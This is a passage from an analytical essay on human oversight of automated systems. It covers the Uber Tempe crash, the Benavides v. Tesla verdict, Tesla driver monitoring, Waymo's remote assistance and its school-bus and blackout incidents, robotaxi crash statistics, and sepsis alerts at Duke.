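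The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her after that.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and along the next lane |
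| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the goals Uber had programmed it to assign to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

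The software calculated that the car would hit her 1.2 seconds before it did. To avoid her, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber allowed the system to. Uber worried that the car might brake violently for things that were not there, so it had programmed the system to pause for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The car did not warn the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the system could brake as hard as Uber allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and started to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

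The system reported no fault during the trip. Kroll and colleagues argue that many accidents happen while every component works as designed, and Tempe is a clear example because Uber's design left emergency braking to Vasquez.

### What the driver did and what Uber had removed

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before leaving the garage, and her account streamed a television show throughout the drive. She looked at that spot for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

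About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. To respond similarly on Mill Avenue, she would have needed a much earlier warning than the one she got.

Uber had removed several things that might have made up for a distracted operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber switched these off during tests because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy.

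Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put a second employee in each car to take notes. It then had the driver take the notes on a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The driver no longer had a colleague who could also watch the road and who might have objected to the driver's phone use.

Uber had a camera pointing at Vasquez, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers. They had reason to check, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. Uber also used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom its software did not properly account for. In effect, Uber relied on operators to make up for this flaw in the software but did little to check that they were doing so.

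When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's automatic braking system active and dropped the one-second pause. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These changes took Uber nine months and some engineering work, but they didn't require a new invention.

### Different outcomes for the driver and the company

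The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there. The agency does not assign legal blame. In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

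Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge", which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone. He sees her streaming as a normal human response to having no task but watching a largely reliable machine. That explains a wandering gaze better than it explains a phone she set up before the car moved. She knew the rule and could easily have followed it. But she had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and seeing the car nearly always drive without trouble may well have made a television show seem harmless.

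So Vasquez deserved some blame, but it is hard to defend how much more harshly she was treated than Uber. The people who switched off the automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator also made deliberate choices, with more time to think, and none of them faced a criminal charge.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, who was a paid employee with three weeks of training, George McGee was a private owner. On 25 April 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides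 v. Tesla, Inc*.

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that Tesla had let owners use Autopilot on roads where it was unsuitable, had done too little to keep them attentive and had led them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

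In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That October the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

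Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. If the court upholds the verdict, they want it to cap the punitive award at three times the net compensation. That cap would be roughly $130 million if "net" means Tesla's own share. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

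That last argument treats two separate questions as one. The jury's percentages compare how much each party's fault contributed to the crash, but punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved. A company can bear a third of the fault and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups oppose any duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is more difficult to answer, because carmakers do need some way of knowing in advance what the law requires of them. But if common practice set the legal standard, companies could avoid liability by all neglecting the same precaution. American courts rejected that idea long ago. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

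### Tesla's system under investigation

Federal regulators have since shifted their focus from Autopilot towards FSD. By March 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations of FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. One, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations, most of them at intersections. Another concerns poor visibility and is directly relevant to what a supervising driver can do.

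FSD relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog or dust can blind. The software should recognise this and alert the driver in time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal, and that NHTSA is examining six more crashes that may be related. By Tesla's own analysis, a software update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

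In July NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla a further request for information. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, NHTSA asked about 15 marketing statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and about a 2024 change that turned the degraded-vision warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. A silent warning might annoy drivers less, but it is also easier to miss, especially in glare.

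Crash reports alone cannot show how dangerous supervised driving is. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, but Tesla had redacted the reasons from the public records. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases in November, with the same kind of redactions. A system can also be engaged without being at fault. In another fatal crash, federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell, 2026). A fair comparison would also need data on how many miles people drive with these systems, and on what kinds of road.

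### What driver monitoring misses

Carmakers have two main ways to check that a driver is supervising the car. A sensor in the steering column can measure the small force of a hand on the wheel, and a camera inside the car can track where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the car detects no sign of attention for a while, it shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually slow down or lock the driver out of the self-driving system.

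The steering sensor is the cruder of the two, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. It can also trigger warnings for drivers who are paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 volunteers who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Over the month, they learned how the warnings worked and became more likely to look away or do something else just after one ended.

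NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that its controls and warnings were, in certain circumstances, insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every vehicle equipped with Autopilot to strengthen those controls and warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update worked.

A camera set to raise an alarm would probably have caught both Vasquez and McGee looking away from the road. It would not have caught the drivers on Victor's test track, who were looking at the object they were about to hit. Nor can a camera tell whether a driver understands what the car is about to do. This monitoring also doesn't tell the driver about the car's condition. A driver looking straight ahead into a low sun, as the rules require, may not know that the car can no longer detect what is ahead.

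### Can a driver agree to this?

Tesla's simplest defence is that its drivers agreed to supervise. They see warnings before they use the system, nobody makes them switch it on, and they can take over at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. By contrast, the 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, and the airport janitors had not agreed to mind robots. Drivers of ordinary cars also sometimes pay too little attention, and most of us still blame a driver who reads a text message and hits someone.

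People can be held to an agreement to do what is within their control. McGee could have left his phone on the floor until he had stopped, and Vasquez could have kept hers in her bag. But nobody can guarantee that they will stay attentive through hours of watching a car that needs no intervention, just as a night worker can't guarantee not to feel sleepy. If a lorry driver agrees to a twenty-hour shift and crashes at the end of it, the driver is at fault for accepting the shift, and the haulage company is also at fault for proposing it, because it knew how such hours affect people. Carmakers are in a similar position to the haulage company, because they have had decades of research on how monitoring affects people.

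A driver's agreement also means less if the driver misunderstood the system. Tesla buyers are suing over what they call deceptive promises about "self-driving". The company has asked an appeal court to end the suit's class-action status, arguing there is no proof that all the buyers saw the statement at issue (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). If the buyers are right about the promises, some owners may have assumed the on-screen warnings were a legal formality.

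A driver's consent might reduce what that driver can claim from Tesla after a crash, but it cannot waive the claims of Angulo or of Benavides Leon's family, because the people outside the car did not consent.

People can supervise a car that drives itself, but they do it badly. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers on Victor's track avoided crashing while looking at the object, but the rest did not. Htin therefore goes too far, in the case of supervised driving, in maintaining that regulators in effect require a breach of duty when they require a task people cannot reliably perform. A few legislators have begun to protect the person in the driving seat while an automated system is in charge, but drivers of supervised cars still depend mostly on the ordinary law of negligence.

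Htin's analysis of that law starts from a formula that also comes from Learned Hand. A party that omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inattention will cause one death for every 100,000 cars and that a court values the loss at $10 million. The expected loss is then $100 per car, so a carmaker is negligent if it leaves out a fully effective precaution that costs $60 per car.

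The formula can find both parties negligent in the same crash. McGee could have left the phone where it was, with almost no effort. Any one driver is unlikely to look away at the worst moment, but among millions of drivers some certainly will, so Tesla can prevent deaths with even a modest improvement in monitoring or a limit on where the system works. Htin also cites the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Applied strictly, that principle would make one party pay for everything and give the other less reason to take care, so a split like the Miami jury's seems better.

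However, the split of responsibility should depend on whether the driver chose a distraction or their attention drifted, whether the car gave a usable warning, and whether the maker knew of the weakness and could have fixed it. A driver who was watching the road in sun glare and got no alert until the last moment should bear far less than McGee's 67 percent, even though both drivers had accepted the same duty to supervise.

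## Robotaxis, their remote helpers and the emergency services

Unlike Tesla's and Uber's systems, a robotaxi doesn't rely on a person behind the wheel to stay alert. But its software still can't resolve every situation, so robotaxi companies employ people in distant offices to advise the cars. When that advice is late or wrong, police officers, firefighters and other road users have to deal with the consequences. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and carries passengers without a driver in more than a dozen American cities and regions.

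### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance is advice that a distant worker gives to a driverless vehicle when its software can't reliably choose what to do. It differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from afar. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies questions about remote assistance. He published their replies in a single file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the reply from Aurora, a company that makes driverless trucks.

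According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request for help when its software classes a situation as ambiguous, sometimes even when the software's confidence is high enough for the car to carry on without an answer. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent who is qualified for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the last passenger left the car clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds and then waits for a request from another car. At Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, the helper can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned next move.

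The car stays in control while it waits for an agent to reply, and Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before a reply arrives. If an agent sends advice, the software compares it with what the sensors detect and can reject it or delay acting on it. In one example Waymo filmed, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests. This spares them long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, and a stream of short tasks probably suits human attention better. But an agent cannot correct a car's mistake unless the car detects that it needs help and sends a request.

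About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only a specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Waymo measures agents' speed and accuracy. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the qualification for live work and has to retrain.

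The companies set different limits on what their helpers can do. The table draws on their letters and on later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Where helpers work | One-way delay in the connection | Can helpers move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | Only to edge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; unused outside training as of February 2026 |
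| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests for help is not relevant to how well its software performs, because the cars resolve most of them on their own.

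A count of requests alone would make the cars look more dependent than they are, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, which would have corrected for that. Without either number, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents are plenty or barely enough, or how much of Waymo's safety record depends on them. Competitors might learn something from the figures, but Waymo could give them to a regulator in confidence.

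The senator's staff also worried about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad. It trains them in the road rules of the places they serve, but the staff did not accept a foreign licence as a substitute for passing an American test. Local knowledge does matter for some questions, such as whether to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road, which drivers in many countries have never had to do.

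The report's concern about delay is weaker. It cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. At 35 mph a car travels about four metres in the 250 milliseconds a signal takes to cross from the Philippines. This would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but very little to someone telling a stationary car whether a road is closed. If every agent is busy with other cars, a request can wait much longer than that before anyone looks at it.

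### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions was required to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while children were boarding.

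An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote helpers the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the Waymo on the right and went by the bus. A helper then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, but nobody crashed.

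The Waymo had acted correctly before it requested help, and would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office took this incident as a reason to doubt them. The assurance is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. For example, if an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But if the car requests help because it cannot tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

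In his report, Markey also asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. The NTSB notice he cites places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines cannot explain the error, and unfamiliarity with American roads is unlikely to. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would not explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car set off. The agent may have erred because the question combined two things, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, but allowed only one answer. Because Waymo also judges agents on speed, the agent might have looked too briefly. As of September 2026, the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not named a probable cause.

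The agent made a mistake, but Waymo had written the question, chosen how many answers it needed and let a single "No" override a car that had already stopped. Waymo also knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. A month earlier, it had reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again too soon. It had already updated the software on all 3,067 affected cars.

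The problem persisted after the update. By January, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 23 violations, some after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The school district reported the violations to the police and asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo had already refused a similar request from the Texas authorities (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district had therefore taken on part of the job of checking whether Waymo's repair worked, although it had no control over the cars.

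On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo replied it had not received a school bus ticket since March. That may reflect a real improvement, but it is not conclusive, because schools close for much of the summer and the police can write a ticket only if somebody records the violation.

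### The San Francisco blackout

Hundreds of robotaxis can stop at once when remote helpers cannot answer all their requests, whereas a single wrong answer affects one car. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

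More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and Waymo eventually suspended the service, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Someone had to go and retrieve a car at least 63 times. At least three of the cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

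A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose that each of 1,500 cars asks for help ten times an hour, and that an agent needs 30 seconds to deal with each request. The number of agents needed is

1,500 × 10 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 125,

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Even 125 agents would keep up only if the requests arrived evenly and nobody took a break. If 70 agents were on duty and served no other city, they could answer 8,400 of the 15,000 requests in the first hour. The remaining 6,600 would still be in the queue, and a car that joined the end of it would wait about 47 minutes. On a normal day, by contrast, 3,000 cars that each asked once an hour would keep only 25 agents busy.

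The real figures may have been quite different. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second check, the checks would have taken about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could have finished in less than an hour. So the requests probably came in bursts, took longer than 30 seconds or came repeatedly from cars that were already stuck. At a hearing of San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote helpers to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

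The calculation does explain why a ratio that works on most days can fail in an emergency. Cars usually need help at different times and for different reasons, so a small team can serve a large fleet. A blackout leaves many of them needing help at once and brings more calls from police and firefighters who need a car moved. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained that they had once waited almost an hour.

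Companies describe stopping as the safe response when a vehicle cannot get advice. Aurora told Markey that its trucks would pull off the freeway, and Waymo said that its cars could find a place to pull over if they lost contact. Stopping is usually safer for the passenger than continuing without advice, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction may be more dangerous for a patient waiting for an ambulance than one that proceeds slowly.

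Waymo pointed out that the dark traffic lights were the main cause of the gridlock, and human drivers contributed too. But a firefighter can shout at a human driver to reverse onto the pavement, whereas an empty robotaxi needs a remote helper or someone at the scene who knows how to move it.

Waymo apologised for the disruption. It has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks, trained its hotline staff further and begun to rank problems by urgency. Reducing unnecessary checks is sensible because it helps even when every agent is busy, but it will not help in an emergency Waymo has not anticipated. The company would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond.

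### Work for police and fire crews

San Francisco officials told the hearing that removing robotaxis was not the city's responsibility and that emergency crews should concentrate on emergencies. Waymo's representatives acknowledged this, and both sides agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to clear its cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. The training is useful, but first responders' employers pay for the hours spent on it unless Waymo covers them.

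Police have also had to manage moving robotaxis. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, weaving slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 the day before. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it reported that its cars had entered closed work areas more than a dozen times.

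On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban applies to tests as well as passenger trips (TechSpot, *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still tests on freeways, but it has gone back to having human specialists supervise from behind the wheel.

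On 20 November Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The remedy is a software update. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that both failures arise because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. When he first came across a traffic break, he didn't know what it was, but he saw a police car swerving with its lights on and stayed behind it.

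Remote helpers can answer such questions only if the car sends them. If the car treats the police vehicle as a slow vehicle to overtake, nothing prompts it to send a request, and the officer ahead must correct it. That officer cannot inspect the car's software or choose where it drives, and is already busy with the hazard that required the traffic break.

Under rules California adopted in 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area, and the fleet has two minutes to respond, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that disobeys may lose its permit. The rules also set standards for remote staff, as Sierra Daily News reports. An electronic order is quicker than phoning a hotline about each car, but somebody still has to send it during an emergency, and it cannot move a car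 that has already broken down.

### How often robotaxis crash

These failures are alarming, but the available comparisons strongly suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

Waymo publishes the largest set of robotaxi crash data. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 percent fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. The figures imply about three such crashes, when human drivers would have had 58.

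The company counts its own crashes from reports that federal law requires and human drivers' crashes from police records. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it also allows for the estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such allowance for serious injuries, so it may understate the human rate for those.

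Two of the method's limits matter for the incidents in Austin, San Francisco and on the freeways. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether Waymo is safe on them. The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. This is a reasonable way to match police records, which leave out vehicles that nothing hit, but it excludes incidents such as an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi or a child's narrow escape beside a school bus.

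Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

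The result varied between cities. IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had driven too little there for the figure to be reliable. The researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to report, and another team might have judged differently. Their choice probably worked against Waymo, because about half of all human crashes go unreported, including many that the law requires people to report.

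Neither comparison covers driverless cars in general, because Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage and outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The institute also warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet. Both comparisons measure cars that could get help from people, so they show that the software and its helpers together have a good record on city streets, but not how the software would do alone.

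### Do fewer crashes justify the unpaid work?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the far deadlier record of human drivers (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He is right that a few frightening videos are a poor reason to keep a safer car off the road. If Waymo's estimate is roughly correct, hundreds of people have avoided injury.

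The emergency services benefit as well. If each injury crash took two hours of police and ambulance time, a figure chosen only for illustration, 841 fewer crashes would have saved nearly 1,700 hours. That is probably far more than crews spent clearing cars during the blackout. A city comparing these hours might decide that it was better off with the robotaxis, even if it had to move some of them itself.

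But Waymo's cars would prevent just as many crashes if the company paid for enough agents and recovery drivers that firefighters didn't have to help. Better safety can therefore justify allowing robotaxis on the streets without justifying the way the company divides the costs. The city would face a harder choice if Waymo could only afford to operate with free help from fire crews, but the company has not argued that this is the case.

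The city also had limited say in the arrangement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles controls the permits to operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission, also a state body, sets the conditions for charging passengers. In August 2026 the commission approved a further Waymo filing under those conditions (CPUC (2026)). Both agencies answer to the state's voters, so the robotaxis operate legitimately. But neither agency has to send a crew when a car blocks a fire engine. Unlike the passengers and the company, the firefighters and the patient in need of an ambulance did not agree to the service.

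Robotaxi companies can fairly expect public services to help with occasional breakdowns, since they pay taxes and firefighters don't bill every motorist whose engine fails. A charge is easier to justify when a business can predict that its normal operations will need public help, and can reduce that need by spending more. Many cities charge the organisers of concerts and football matches for extra policing for this reason, even though the events are lawful and popular. Cities could similarly charge robotaxi companies for each car that a public employee has to move and for the time that crews lose on the hotline.

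Charging Waymo would pay the fire department for its time, but it would not help someone who had waited an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance. That person's loss also isn't cancelled because a stranger elsewhere in the city avoided a crash. Waymo therefore owes the public more than payment after a blackout. Before the next one, it should have enough staff, as well as cars that can move out of the way without their help.

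## Nurses and sepsis alerts in hospitals

Waymo's cars send requests for help to people whose job is to answer them, but hospital software sends warnings to nurses and doctors who are already busy with patients. Many of these warnings are for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and most of them are false alarms. Someone has to work out which warnings need action and then persuade colleagues to act. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a small team of nurses did this job.

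### How a patient's records become an alert

In sepsis, the immune system overreacts to an infection and damages the body's tissues and organs. More than 1.7 million Americans are treated for it each year and about 250,000 die, according to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*. Treatment usually follows a standard plan of antibiotics and fluids, and the sooner it starts the better. Recognising sepsis is harder because no single test confirms that it has begun, and blood cultures, which can reveal the underlying infection, take a day or two, as Elish explains in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). Specialists who review the same records often disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

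A prediction tool searches the hospital's electronic records for early signs of sepsis. It uses information that stays the same during a visit, such as age and earlier illnesses, and information that changes, such as temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs given. A statistical model built from thousands of past patients' records turns this information into a risk score, which the software updates every 15 minutes or every hour. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts someone. A doctor at Duke told Elish that if the threshold is too low, the tool alerts staff so often that they ignore it, while a threshold that is too high puts patients at risk.

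### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital runs such a tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. The tool flags 80 percent of those 50 and, by mistake, 15 percent of the other 950.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 142 | 182 |
| No alert | 10 | 808 | 818 |

The tool sorts about 85 percent of the patients correctly, but only 40 of its 182 alerts, or 22 percent, are correct. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alerts. On a ward where 20 percent of patients develop sepsis, 57 percent of the same tool's alerts would be correct.

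If a nurse needs ten minutes to read a patient's chart and phone a doctor, the 182 alerts take about 30 hours, nearly 24 of them spent on false alarms. That is about 46 minutes for each real case, which seems a short time for a disease this deadly, but nurses have to find it in shifts that were already full. The average also doesn't reflect how people are affected when four out of five warnings are wrong.

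Nurses who get many false alerts start to respond more slowly, check less carefully or dismiss alerts without reading them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Drivers who supervise a self-driving car stop paying attention because the car is nearly always right, whereas nurses with alarm fatigue do so because the tool is usually wrong. If the staff in the example dismissed half the alerts without looking, the same software would help find about 20 cases instead of 40. At Duke, nurses dismissed 63.4 percent of the alerts from an earlier warning system for deteriorating patients. Many of those dismissals may have been correct, but the figure shows how little weight the nurses gave the alerts.

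A hospital can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false alarm rate to 5 percent, but the tool then catches only 60 percent of cases. The nurses get about 78 alerts instead of 182, and the tool misses ten more patients with sepsis.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Doctors and data scientists at Duke built Sepsis Watch, and the emergency department began using it in November 2018. Emergency doctors had learned to ignore pop-up messages, and the developers did not want to send them more. According to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the developers instead chose the rapid response nurses, a team that goes wherever in the hospital a patient is getting worse.

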